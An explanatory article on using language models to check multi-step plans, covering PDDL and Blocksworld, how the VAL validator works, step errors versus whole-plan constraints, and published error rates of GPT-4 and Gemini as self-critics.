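# Language models as checkers of multi-step plans: step errors and whole-plan constraints

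## What makes a plan valid, and what a checker has to do

A plan is an ordered list of actions meant to lead from a starting situation to a goal, such as a travel itinerary, a delivery schedule, or the moves of a robot arm. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, write all these kinds of plans. People also ask them to judge whether a plan would work before anyone acts on it, and to identify what is wrong if it wouldn't. A model used this way is called a critic, and when it judges a plan it wrote itself, this is called self-critique.

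To measure how good a critic is, researchers need plans already known to be valid or invalid. Whether a holiday itinerary is valid can be a matter of taste. Automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, offers problems with rules explicit enough for an ordinary program to check whether a plan succeeds. Much of the evidence about model critics comes from such problems, so it matters exactly what the program computes.

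### Planning tasks and valid plans

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) gives the standard definition of a planning task as a tuple Π = ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩. S is a set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment, and A is a set of actions. The function γ(s, a) gives the state that results from taking action a in state s, and is undefined when a cannot be taken in s. The initial state is s₀, and G is the set of states that satisfy the goal.

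A plan ⟨a₁, …, a_T⟩ then produces a sequence of states, s_t = γ(s_{t−1}, a_t). The plan is executable if every action a_t is possible in s_{t−1}, the state before it. It is valid if it is executable and the last state, s_T, is in G.

So a plan can fail in two ways. A step error is an action that cannot happen in the situation the plan has reached by then. A goal failure is a plan whose actions are all possible but whose final situation does not meet the goal. The two do not overlap, because a goal failure presupposes that every action runs. A plan that breaks at step 3 counts as a step error whatever its later steps would have achieved. (Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues keep a further bin for malformed output, such as a step that names an object that does not exist.)

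In plans written by the four older models in the study, step errors were far more common than missed goals. Depending on the prompting method, 46 to 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an impossible action, while 2.5 to 9% ran to the end but missed the goal. The study deliberately excluded models trained for long reasoning, which it warns may behave differently.

### PDDL and Blocksworld

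S is usually too large to write out state by state. Even ten blocks on a table can be arranged into towers in almost 59 million ways. Planning researchers instead use PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, a community standard since 1998. A PDDL domain lists the actions and the kinds of fact that can be true or false. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold when someone takes it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. All other facts stay the same. A PDDL problem adds the objects, the facts true at the start, and the goal.

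Blocksworld is the field's stock example. There are blocks, a table, and one arm that holds at most one block. A block is "clear" if nothing sits on it and the arm is not holding it. Four actions make up the whole domain:

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up x | x clear, x on table, arm empty | arm holds x | x clear, x on table, arm empty |
| put down x | arm holds x | x on table, x clear, arm empty | arm holds x |
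| stack x on y | arm holds x, y clear | x on y, x clear, arm empty | arm holds x, y clear |
| unstack x from y | x on y, x clear, arm empty | arm holds x, y clear | x on y, x clear, arm empty |

### How a validator simulates a plan

An external validator is a program, not a language model, that checks a plan against formally written rules. The usual one is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, describe. It began as support for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans. For a plain sequence of actions its procedure is a short loop:

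1. Set the current state to the start.
2. Take the next action and test its preconditions against the current state. If one fails, the plan is not executable.
3. Remove the facts that the action makes false, then add the facts that it makes true. The result is the new current state.
4. When no actions remain, test the goal in the current state.

The checker needs only one pass through the plan, because the current state contains everything about the past that a later precondition could depend on.

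VAL's settings determine how much it reports. In its simplest form, it reports only that the plan failed. A verbose mode lists the actions that failed, and an advice module identifies the facts that would have to change for each failed precondition to hold. Howey and colleagues built the advice module for human planners in space operations, who would otherwise have to find one wrong fact inside a long compound condition.

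A validator is sound if it never accepts a plan that breaks the rules it was given. Researchers generally grade a critic against VAL's verdicts, which they treat as correct. That is a good approximation, but *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) reports bugs that made VAL accept some incorrect plans. The paper also presents a replacement validator for part of PDDL, with a machine-checked proof that the program matches the definition of a valid plan.

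### One valid plan and two broken ones

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) includes a small planning problem in its prompts. At the start, the red block is on the blue block and the yellow block is on the orange block, with blue and orange on the table. The goal is to have orange on red. The first plan below comes from the paper, and the other two are variations on it. Each cell gives an action and then the resulting state. A block named alone is on the table.

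| Step | Valid plan | Step error | Goal failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack yellow from orange. *Red on blue; orange; arm holds yellow* | Unstack yellow from orange. *Red on blue; orange; arm holds yellow* | Unstack yellow from orange. *Red on blue; orange; arm holds yellow* |
| 2 | Put down yellow. *Red on blue; orange; yellow* | Stack yellow on red. *Yellow on red on blue; orange* | Put down yellow. *Red on blue; orange; yellow* |
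| 3 | Pick up orange. *Red on blue; yellow; arm holds orange* | Pick up orange. *Yellow on red on blue; arm holds orange* | Pick up orange. *Red on blue; yellow; arm holds orange* |
| 4 | Stack orange on red. *Orange on red on blue; yellow* | Stack orange on red. *Impossible: red is not clear* | Stack orange on yellow. *Red on blue; orange on yellow* |
| Goal | Met | Not tested | Not met |

In the middle plan, step 4 is identical to the last step of the valid plan, and step 2 is legal. The plan fails because step 2 puts yellow where step 4 needs a clear surface. A validator reports the error at step 4, where the precondition fails. In the right-hand plan, no step fails, but the last state does not satisfy the goal.

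Language models usually receive these tasks in English. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues describe the rules, the start and the goal to the model in prose, and give the PDDL only to the validator. Mystery Blocksworld, a second version of the domain, keeps the same structure but gives the actions and facts misleading names. For example, the action "succumb" is possible only when the fact "pain" holds of the object. The renaming doesn't affect VAL, which only matches symbols. A drop in a language model's performance between the two versions therefore suggests that the model relies on the words' ordinary meanings.

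### Constraints on the whole plan

So far the goal concerns only the last state. Much of what people ask of a plan concerns the way there. A whole-plan constraint is a requirement that a checker can judge only from many or all steps together. The common kinds are:

- sums: c(a₁) + … + c(a_T) ≤ B, where c is an action's cost and B the budget;
- counts, such as at most two night trains;
- ordering, such as the visa office before the border;
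- deadlines;
- coverage, such as a visit to every museum on a list.

PDDL gained a notation for many of these when Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, prepared the language for the fifth planning competition. They take the trajectory of a plan, the states with their times ⟨(S₀, 0), (S₁, t₁), …, (S_n, t_n)⟩, and redefine validity over it. Earlier versions required the goal to hold in S_n. In PDDL3 the trajectory as a whole has to satisfy the goal, which may now contain operators like these:

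| Operator | Condition on the trajectory | Example from the 2005 report |
|---|---|---|
| always φ | φ holds in every state | a fragile block never has anything on it |
| sometime φ | φ holds in at least one state | each block leaves its place at least once |
| at-most-once φ | φ holds during at most one unbroken stretch | no truck visits the same city twice |
| within t φ | φ holds in some state no later than time t | something must happen within 10 steps |
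| sometime-before φ ψ | whenever φ holds, ψ held in some earlier state | a truck enters one city only after visiting another |
| sometime-after φ ψ | whenever φ holds, ψ holds then or later | a taxi back at the depot after use gets a cleaning |

Small differences in wording change the requirement. "At some point all blocks are on the table" requires a single state in which all of them are there, whereas "every block is at some point on the table" allows them to be there at different times. PDDL can express a limit on a sum without a separate operator. It can keep a numeric quantity such as total cost in the state, each action can increase that quantity, and a budget becomes an inequality that must hold at the end.

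Gerevini and Long (2006) note in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* that some constraints on the whole plan are safety conditions, legal requirements or operating procedures. An agent could physically break them, but a valid plan must respect them. The operators that express these constraints are not allowed in preconditions. In a plain sequence of actions, a precondition still refers only to the state in which its action happens.

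A travel plan shows why these faults are hard to detect and to assign to one step. Three days cost 340, 350 and 330, for a total of 1,020, but the cap for the trip is 1,000. A checker that judges only whether each day looks reasonable will pass all three, because no day is extravagant or much different from the others. If it keeps a running total (340, 690, 1,020), the breach appears on day three, even though that is the cheapest day. The fault isn't specific to day three, since saving 20 on any of the days would repair the plan.

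### Where a fault shows, and how much of the plan a checker must read

Where a fault shows in a plan is a separate property from how much of the plan someone has to read to see it. Equating step errors with local faults and whole-plan constraints with global ones confuses the two.

In the Blocksworld example, the step error appears at step 4 but depends on step 2. If ten harmless moves of other blocks came between them, the plan would still fail at a single step, the attempt to stack orange on red, but the cause would be more than ten steps earlier. The distance makes no difference to VAL, because the current state it tracks still includes the fact that red is not clear. A critic given only the text of the plan has to work out that state itself.

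Conversely, a limit on a sum over many actions can be checked one step at a time if the state records the running total. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues include a domain in which an agent assigns traffic to servers of limited capacity. The state records each server's current load, and the action that assigns traffic has the precondition that the load be below capacity. An overload is therefore a step error that anyone with the current state can detect.

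Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues (2021) turned this into a general method in *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away*. They translate a problem with trajectory constraints into a classical problem without them, which has a solution exactly when the original does. Whether a fault is a step error or a violation of a whole-plan constraint therefore depends partly on what the state records.

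| Fault | Where it shows | What a checker must read in the plan's text |
|---|---|---|
| The arm picks up a block right after picking up another | One step | Two neighbouring steps |
| The arm stacks a block on one that an action covered ten steps earlier | One step | Everything since the covering action |
| The last state misses the goal | The end | Every action that affects the goal facts |
| The total cost exceeds the cap | No particular step | Every step with a price |
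| A required stop is missing | No particular step | The entire plan |

Trajectory constraints themselves differ in how many states a checker must read to show a violation. One state with something on top of a fragile block is enough to show that a plan violates "always clear". To show that a plan violates "sometime at the museum", the checker has to read every state and find no visit to the museum.

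A critic might catch more step errors than budget breaches because checking a budget takes arithmetic, because it means taking more text into account, or because the step errors in the test sat next to their causes. Results grouped only by kind of fault are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Scoring a critic

A critic's verdict and the true status of the plan combine in four ways:

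| | Critic calls the plan valid | Critic calls the plan invalid |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan is valid** | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| **Plan is invalid** | False acceptance | Detection |

The planning papers use terms from medical testing, such as "false positive", and treat "valid" as the positive result. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), a false positive is an invalid plan that the critic marks as valid. Readers who think of the critic as a fault detector will expect the term to mean a valid plan that the critic rejects.

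The detection rate is the share of invalid plans of a given kind that the critic calls invalid. It equals one minus the false acceptance rate on the same plans. It has to be read together with the false rejection rate, because a critic that rejects everything detects every invalid plan, and one that accepts everything never rejects a valid plan. Overall accuracy can also mislead. If 90% of the plans in a test set are valid, a critic that accepts everything scores 90%.

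The reliability of an acceptance also depends on the share of plans that are valid. Suppose a critic detects 80% of invalid plans and wrongly rejects 5% of valid ones. If 50 of 100 plans are valid, it accepts on average 47.5 valid plans and 10 invalid ones, so about one in six accepted plans is invalid. If the writer is weak and only 10 of the 100 plans are valid, the same critic accepts on average 9.5 valid plans and 18 invalid ones, so about two thirds of accepted plans are invalid.

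A correct verdict can also rest on a wrong reason. Stechly and colleagues therefore mark three things separately: whether the critic calls the plan invalid, whether it names the right kind of fault, and whether it identifies the unmet precondition or goal. The detection rate covers only the first. That may be enough for someone who only wants to block bad plans, but a writer trying to repair a plan needs the other two.

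### Whether checking is easier than finding

Much of the early optimism about self-critique rested on an argument from computer science that, for many problems, checking a proposed solution is far easier than finding one. The complexity class NP contains problems whose solutions are easy to verify, and the hardest of them seem to have no fast solution method. Stechly and colleagues use the example of graph colouring, which means assigning colours to the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Finding such an assignment may take a long search, but checking one only requires looking at each link once.

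Plans are similarly easier to check than to find. Someone choosing among four possible actions at each of ten steps faces 4¹⁰ sequences, a little over a million. Checking one sequence requires testing the preconditions of each of its ten actions and then testing whether it reaches the goal. By this reasoning, a model that writes poor plans could still judge them well and could improve its own work by discarding the plans that fail.

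Valmeekam et al. and Stechly et al. object that these results concern algorithms. They argue that a language model does something closer to approximate retrieval, producing text that resembles its training data. If they are right, the number of operations in the best checking procedure is a poor guide to how well the model checks plans.

The retrieval part of this objection is a hypothesis about how models work. The two papers that proposed it tested GPT-4, and it is more contestable for models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. But the objection doesn't depend on it, because a system may not follow a short checking procedure even when one exists. A critic may instead judge a plan by how much it resembles good plans, and the plan with the step error in the Blocksworld table closely resembles one because each of its four moves is ordinary on its own.

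Even a model that follows the procedure, writing down the state after every action, has to get every state update right to accept a plan, though it can reject one after finding a single real fault. If each update is correct 99% of the time and mistakes are independent, the model gets every update in a 50-action plan right only about 60% of the time.

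## How often model critics accept invalid plans

Much of the evidence on how often model critics accept invalid plans comes from two papers by a group at Arizona State University. Both tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. For Blocksworld, one paper reports a false acceptance rate of 84% and the other 18.6%. Both figures can be right because they count different things. The gap comes largely from what happens when a critic and a planner work in a loop.

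### GPT-4 as judge of its own plans

Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023 on 100 randomly generated Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 wrote a plan after reading the rules in English, one example problem with its solution, and the problem to solve. In a separate prompt, GPT-4 acted as the critic and judged whether the plan was valid, given the rules, the problem and the plan but no example of a checked plan. If the critic rejected the plan, its explanation was returned to the GPT-4 planner, which wrote a new one. This repeated until the critic accepted a plan or 15 rounds had passed. VAL then checked the last plan.

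| | Critic accepted | Critic rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final plan valid | 54 | 1 | 55 |
| Final plan invalid | 38 | 7 | 45 |

The critic accepted 38 of the 45 invalid final plans (84%) and rejected 1 of the 55 valid ones (2%). Its verdict was correct for 61 of the 100 plans, compared with 55 if it had accepted every plan. Of the 92 plans it accepted, 38 (41%) would have failed if carried out.

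GPT-4 still solved more problems with the loop (55) than with its first plan alone (40). Valmeekam and colleagues caution that the critic may not account for all of this gain, since the loop also gives the writer more tries. The same loop with VAL as the critic solved 88, and they think the false acceptances probably explain this large gap.

### Error rates on a prepared set of plans

Stechly and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as a critic outside the loop, asking it for one verdict on each plan in a prepared set. The set had five plans for each of 100 Blocksworld problems: a correct one, one with an impossible action, one that runs to the end but misses the goal, a random sequence of actions, and one that GPT-4 had written. Of these 500 plans, 155 were valid. The researchers did the same for Mystery Blocksworld, the version with misleading names.

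They also tested graph colouring and the Game of 24, two puzzles that involve no plan. In the Game of 24, the solver combines four given numbers by arithmetic to make 24.

| Task | Invalid answers accepted | Valid answers rejected | Accepted, out of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 64 of 345 (18.6%) | 24 of 155 (15.5%) | 195 of 500 |
| Game of 24 | 320 of 3,071 (10.4%) | 213 of 1,029 (20.7%) | 1,136 of 4,100 |
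| Graph colouring | 25 of 382 (6.5%) | 113 of 118 (95.8%) | 30 of 500 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 2 of 397 (0.5%) | 100 of 103 (97.1%) | 5 of 500 |

GPT-4 accepted only five of the 500 Mystery Blocksworld plans, which is why its result in the first column of figures is best on that set. Its accuracy there was 79.6%, compared with the 79.4% it would have scored by rejecting every plan.

GPT-4 did worse on graph colouring. It accepted 6.5% of the wrong colourings and 4.2% of the correct ones, so an acceptance was, if anything, slight evidence against the colouring. Rejecting every colouring would have been right 76.4% of the time, compared with 72.4% for GPT-4. In both tasks the false acceptance rate is low only because the critic accepted almost nothing.

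The critic's bias also changed with the task, from far too lenient in the Blocksworld loop to far too strict in Mystery Blocksworld, which has exactly the same structure. Valmeekam and colleagues accordingly blame false acceptances, while Stechly and colleagues blame false rejections, which can make a loop throw away a correct answer the writer has already found. Adding GPT-4 as its own critic cut the number of problems it solved from 4 to 0 out of 100 in Mystery Blocksworld, and from 16 to 2 out of 100 colouring problems. The critic rejected almost every answer until time ran out, and the last attempt was usually worse than one it had rejected.

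The wording of the prompt also changed the error rates. Stechly and colleagues repeated the Blocksworld test with two other prompts. One asked for the reasons before the verdict instead of after it. The other asked for chain of thought, in which the model works through the problem in writing before it answers.

| Blocksworld prompt | Invalid plans accepted | Valid plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.6% | 15.5% |
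| Reasons before verdict | 22.1% | 8.4% |
| Chain of thought | 7.6% | 23.9% |

False acceptance varies by a factor of three across the rows, although the model and the 500 plans are the same in each. Each time one error rate fell, the other rose, as would happen if the prompts mainly changed how readily the critic accepted any plan. But the prompts must have had some other effect too, since chain of thought removed 38 false acceptances and added 13 false rejections. Chain of thought helped more clearly in the Game of 24, where it cut false acceptance to 0.2% and false rejection to 4.3%. In Mystery Blocksworld it lowered false rejection to 73%, so the critic still rejected most of the valid plans.

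The Blocksworld figures are inconsistent. In the other three tasks, the error counts match the accuracy that Stechly and colleagues report. In Blocksworld, 64 false acceptances and 24 false rejections leave 412 correct verdicts out of 500, but the reported accuracy is 359. Their breakdown of the same test by kind of plan gives the same number of false rejections but only 49 false acceptances, which would make the false acceptance rate 14%. The 18.6% rate is therefore approximate, though a correction of this size would not bring it close to 84%.

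### Why 84% and 18.6% can both be right

The count of verdicts on final plans includes every invalid plan the critic wrongly accepts, because the loop stops once the critic accepts a plan. It includes a correct rejection only if that rejection comes in the last permitted round, because after any earlier rejection the loop discards the plan and requests another.

The 84% is therefore the share of failed problems on which the critic had accepted an invalid plan by the time the loop ended, not the chance that GPT-4 accepts a given invalid plan.

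The same rule hides false rejections. If the critic rejects a valid plan in round 3, the writer replaces it and the error isn't counted. A false rejection is counted only if it happens in the final round, which helps explain why the rate is 2% in the loop and 15.5% on the prepared set.

Valmeekam and colleagues do not give a false acceptance rate per verdict, but we can calculate a minimum from their published counts. The loop took 3.48 rounds per problem on average, so the critic gave about 348 verdicts over 100 problems. At least 55 of these were on valid plans, because 55 of the final plans were valid, which leaves at most 293 verdicts on invalid plans. The critic accepted exactly 38 invalid plans in the whole experiment, because an acceptance always ends the loop. The false acceptance rate was therefore at least 38/293, or about 13%. If the critic also rejected some valid plans in earlier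 rounds, fewer than 293 of the plans were invalid and the rate was higher.

A rate of 13% may look too low to produce 84%, but repetition gets it there. Say that the writer never finds a valid plan for some problem, and that the critic accepts each bad plan with probability a, independently of its other verdicts. The chance that at least one bad plan gets through in n rounds is then

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

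On a problem the writer cannot solve, a critic with a = 0.13 has an 88% chance of approving at least one invalid plan in n = 15 attempts. With a = 0.186 the chance is 95%, even though the critic rejects more than four in five invalid plans.

The mix of plans also widens the gap between the two papers. Of the 345 invalid plans in the prepared set, 100 were random sequences of actions, worse than any planner would produce. GPT-4 rejected all of them, which lowered its false acceptance rate. Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted 17 of the 45 invalid plans it had written itself, or 38%. With so few plans, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 52%, but even the bottom of that range is above 18.6%. The 38% figure is more relevant to anyone considering using a model to check its own plans.

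### What an acceptance is worth

How likely an accepted plan is to work depends on the writer as well as the critic. Let p be the share of the writer's plans that are valid, a the false acceptance rate, and b the false rejection rate. Out of all plans, a share p(1 − b) is valid and accepted, and a share (1 − p)a is invalid and accepted. The valid share of the accepted plans is therefore

V = p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a]

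The same relation is easier to calculate mentally using odds. The odds that an accepted plan is valid equal the odds before the check, p/(1 − p), multiplied by (1 − b)/a. The critic affects the result only through this second factor, which is 0.845/0.186, or about 4.5, on the prepared Blocksworld plans and below 1 in graph colouring.

GPT-4 solved 40% of the Blocksworld problems at the first attempt (p = 0.40). Suppose a critic accepts 18.6% of invalid plans (a = 0.186) and rejects 15.5% of valid ones (b = 0.155). In a single pass over 100 first plans, it would accept about 45, of which 34 would be valid and 11 invalid, so about 75% of the accepted plans would be valid (V). It would reject the other 55, including six valid plans.

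If every round were like the first, more rounds would leave the share of accepted plans that are valid at 75%. Each round would add valid and invalid plans in the same proportion, until nearly all 100 problems had an accepted plan and about 25 of these plans were wrong.

In the actual loop, 54 of the 92 accepted plans were valid, which is 59% rather than the 75% the formula gives. (The 55% of problems solved also counts one valid plan that the critic rejected at the end, and it is a share of all 100 problems.) So at least one of the formula's assumptions fails in the experiment.

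One assumption behind the formula is that p, the chance that the writer's plan is valid, is the same for every problem and every round. In a loop, easy problems finish early because the writer soon produces a valid plan and the critic soon accepts it. Hard problems go through more rounds, and each round gives the critic another chance to accept an invalid plan. As an extreme case, suppose the writer always solves 40 of the 100 problems and never solves the other 60, so that p still averages 0.40. With the same critic, all 40 easy problems end with a valid accepted plan and about 57 of the 60 hard ones end with an invalid accepted plan, so 41% of accepted plans are valid. The observed 59% lies between this and the 75% that the formula gives when all problems are equally hard.

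The number of loops that reached the round limit also suggests that problems differed a lot. A loop can end with a rejected plan only if it reaches the limit, so all eight problems with rejected final plans did. They account for about 120 of the 348 verdicts. If the critic had been equally likely to accept a plan in every round on every problem, an average of 3.48 rounds would imply that fewer than one problem in 100 reached the limit.

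It is also doubtful that the critic's errors are independent. Valmeekam and colleagues ran GPT-4 at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same output each time it receives the same input. The critic's prompt contained only the rules, the problem and the current plan. If the writer resubmitted a plan, the critic would very likely repeat its verdict, right or wrong, and it would probably do the same for a near copy with the same flaw. If a critic misses a certain kind of mistake, more rounds or a second check by the same critic would catch fewer invalid plans than the formula for independent errors predicts.

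Finally, the 18.6% false acceptance rate comes from a set with many invalid plans that are easy to reject. Replacing it in the formula with the 38% from GPT-4's own plans lowers V to 60%, almost exactly what the loop produced. Also using the false rejection rate from those plans (2 of 55) gives 63%. I would not rely heavily on this explanation, because the 38% is based on only 45 invalid plans, and differences in difficulty between problems could also account for the gap between the formula's original prediction and the loop's result. The published totals are not detailed enough to separate the two explanations.

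The formula also gives the accuracy a critic needs. Suppose a user wants 99% of accepted plans to be valid, and the false rejection rate stays at 15.5%. If the writer gets 40% of its plans right, the critic can accept at most about 0.6% of invalid plans, and if the writer gets 90% right, the limit rises to nearly 8%. The chain-of-thought critic rejects 23.9% of valid plans, which lowers its limit with the stronger writer to about 6.9%. It accepts 7.6% of invalid plans, so it would narrowly miss the 99% target even with that writer, and it would miss by a wide margin with GPT-4 as the writer.

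Lower error rates on the prepared plans did not lead to more solved problems in the loop. With chain of thought, the formula predicts that 87% of accepted plans are valid, up from 75%. But when Stechly and colleagues put that critic in the Blocksworld loop, GPT-4 solved 53 problems, against 55 with the original prompt. Part of the reason may be that the number of problems solved is a rough measure of a critic. Rejecting an invalid plan helps only if the writer then finds a valid one that the critic accepts, and this critic rejected almost a quarter of the valid plans.

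### The plan-verification task in PlanBench

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) includes an earlier and stricter test, plan verification, among its eight kinds of task about planning and the effects of actions. The prompt shows the language model three checked examples: a plan that reaches its goal, one that runs but misses the goal, and one with an impossible action. The model then has to judge a new plan. If it answers that the plan is invalid, it must also name either the first impossible action and at least one precondition that fails, or at least one goal that the plan leaves unmet.

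As a checker, GPT-4 got 352 of 600 Blocksworld problems right (58.7%), and InstructGPT-3, an older OpenAI model, got 72 (12%). GPT-4 wrote a valid plan for 206 of the 600 problems (34%), and InstructGPT-3 for 41 (7%). Both models scored higher at checking than at planning, as we would expect if checking is easier. The comparison is loose, though, because a model only has to answer "valid" to get a valid plan right. If a third of the plans were valid, as in the examples, a critic that always answered "valid" would score 33%, nearly three times InstructGPT-3's score.

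A model that correctly calls a plan invalid but names the wrong precondition fails the item, so the remaining 41% can't be read as GPT-4's verdict error rate. Stechly and colleagues scored verdicts separately. Across their 300 prepared plans of the same three kinds, GPT-4 gave the right verdict on 246 (82%), but it got everything it had to report right on only 98 (33%). Their prompt contained no checked examples, which may be one reason GPT-4 did better on PlanBench.

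### Since GPT-4

All these rates are for models from 2023 or earlier, before developers trained models to reason at length before answering, so they are a poor guide to the error rates of current models. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since reported gains from self-critique in which the critic checks a plan action by action, so the weak results of the 2023 loop are not a limit on how well self-critique can work.

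Lenient checking remained a problem after GPT-4. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) studies systems where several language-model agents share a task, and compares generic checks with checks that the planning model writes for the task at hand. The generic checks seldom rejected correct work but often accepted incorrect work, and the paper attributes both tendencies to their flexibility. The tailored checks generally accepted less incorrect work, though on two programming benchmarks they sometimes rejected more correct work. GPT-4's chain-of-thought prompt showed a similar tradeoff, with fewer false acceptances but more false rejections. The 2025 tests covered tasks such as mathematics and programming, so their rates are not direct evidence about Blocksworld.

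## Checking action by action, and voting over several checks

In 2023, researchers who used GPT-4 as a critic asked it to judge the plan but largely let it choose how to check. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) instructs the critic to go through the plan one action at a time and write out the state after each. With this instruction, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro solved far more problems by criticising its own plans, without an external validator. The group works at Google DeepMind and used models from October 2024, so its results are a reply to the 2023 papers but a poor measure of current models.

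### The loop and the critic's instruction

The loop has the same outline as the one Valmeekam and colleagues ran with GPT-4:

1. The model writes a plan. In most of the experiments its prompt contains the domain's rules in PDDL, 16 solved example problems and the problem to solve.
2. In a separate call, the same model checks the plan.
3. If the critic calls the plan correct, the loop ends.
4. Otherwise the failed plan and its critique go into the writer's prompt, together with all earlier failures, and the writer tries again.

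The loop allows ten revisions and then returns the last plan. VAL scores that plan but gives no feedback during the loop. Bohnet and colleagues also ran the loop with VAL as the critic, to see how well the same writer would do with a perfect checker.

For each action, the critic is instructed to look up the preconditions in the domain definition, test them against the current state, then apply the action and write out the resulting state. It must not skip any action and must end with one of three verdicts: the plan is correct, the plan is wrong, or the plan does not reach the goal.

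This follows VAL's procedure, but in English, and the model's own text serves as the memory. In the earlier Blocksworld plan with a step error, a critic that has written "red is not clear" after steps 2 and 3 can find the fault at step 4 by reading the lines just above.

### Results with Gemini 1.5 Pro

The table shows the percentage of problems solved. In Logistics, trucks and planes deliver packages, and in Mini-Grid, a robot uses keys to get through rooms. The last column is the critic's gain divided by the gain from a perfect checker.

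| Task | First plan | Loop with critic | Loop with perfect checker | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8 | 85.5 | 91.5 | 86% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 | 63% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3 | 35.2 | 37.3 | 86% |
| Logistics | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 | 95% |
| Logistics, harder | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 | 70% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7 | 75.2 | 79.8 | 79% |
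| Mini-Grid, harder | 39.7 | 43.5 | 52.3 | 30% |

GPT-4 gained 15 of a possible 48 points (31%) in the 2023 Blocksworld loop. Gemini did much better on every task except the harder Mini-Grid set, where the gain is within the margin of error (about four points either way on each score). In Mystery Blocksworld, the critic does almost as well as the perfect checker, but more than 60% of the problems remain unsolved with either one, mainly because the writer seldom produces a valid plan.

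The two studies differ in more than the critic's instruction. Bohnet and colleagues used a newer model, PDDL instead of English, and 16 worked examples instead of one. They partly separated these factors by running Gemini on 3–5 blocks with one example and the critic prompts from Stechly and colleagues:

| Language | Critic prompt | First plan | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Original | 18.5 | 19.2 |
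| English | Chain of thought | 20.3 | 29.7 |
| PDDL | Original | 40.3 | 47.3 |
| PDDL | Chain of thought | 39.2 | 65.0 |

Using the newer model alone was not enough to make the old English set-up work well. PDDL roughly doubled the share of first plans that worked, and chain of thought gave a larger gain in PDDL than in English. The best results depend on combining several favourable choices, so asking a model in plain English to check a plan is likely to give worse results.

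Accuracy can improve without all 16 worked examples. It rose in all nine further domains, where the writer was given only one example. The gains ranged from three points, in a domain that was nearly solved already, to 96 points, in a domain that went from 3.8% to 100%. With only 21 problems per domain, the individual figures are rough.

### What the instruction contributes

The best evidence about the mechanism comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see how much each contributes. Bohnet and colleagues shortened the critic's instruction in stages and ran each version on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks. The critic's prompts in these runs included no worked examples of checks. The last column is half the reported number of model calls per problem, since each round takes one call to write a plan and one to check it.

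| Critic's instruction | First plan (%) | After the loop (%) | Plans written per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 55.7 | 79.5 | 3.1 |
| Without the domain definition | 56.0 | 74.4 | 2.9 |
| Without the three-part instruction as well | 55.2 | 64.0 | 2.1 |
| Only told to check by chain of thought | 56.1 | 57.5 | 1.7 |

Removing the domain definition lowers the score by about five points. The drop is probably small because Blocksworld is so common in textbooks that the model can apply the rules without being given them. In an unfamiliar domain, a critic without the rules would have little to check the plan against.

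The largest drop, about ten points, comes from removing the instruction to look up preconditions, test them and write out the next state. The critic is still told to verify every action, so telling it to be thorough is not enough without a procedure. With only the instruction to use chain of thought, the loop gains 1.4 points, which is within the margin of error.

That bottom row also bears on a doubt raised in the 2023 work, that a loop might help only because the writer gets more tries. The chain-of-thought critic led to about 700 requests for replacement plans over the 1,000 problems, and the number solved rose by 14. The critic with the full instruction led to about 2,050 requests, and the number solved rose by 238. Extra tries help little if the critic rejects correct plans or accepts flawed replacements.

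This partly reconciles the two sides. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026), a paper on training models to repair workflows, still cites Stechly and colleagues' finding that self-critique can degrade planning. Both results can be true, because "self-critique" covers prompts whose effects range from harmful to very helpful.

False acceptance remained the critic's main error even with the full instruction. On the 3–7 block test set, 20.5% of the final plans were invalid, compared with 7.3% when VAL was the critic. Bohnet and colleagues found that false acceptances accumulate over the rounds, which is unavoidable because the loop ends at the first acceptance. They also report very few false rejections, but the loop hides most of those, as it did in 2023.

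### Slips in the written-out state

The paper prints some of Gemini's checks in full, and they contain mistakes that VAL could not make. In one, the critic correctly rejects a plan at step 9 because the arm tries to pick up block b2 while b3 is on top of it, but it also treats b2 as not being on the table, where step 4 had put it. In the check of the next plan, the state written after step 4 no longer includes the fact that b3 is clear, yet at step 5 the critic marks that fact as true "from previous step". A later check ends with a state in which b3 is both clear and not clear.

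None of these slips changed a verdict. Gemini seems to use the written state as a reminder and fill gaps from the rest of the text, so it is less affected by errors in the list than a program that follows the list literally. Filling gaps this way could also lead a critic to assume a precondition that no longer holds.

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) shows what can happen when a program does take predicted states literally. In a small simulated project, a planner that looked two steps ahead, using a language model to predict each next state, scored 0.0. A simple rule with no lookahead scored 5.0, and a planner that looked three steps ahead with a verified program scored 7.5. The paper cautions that some of the model's replies were unreadable rather than wrong, and the planner treated those as "nothing changes". Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that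 predicted states are correct.

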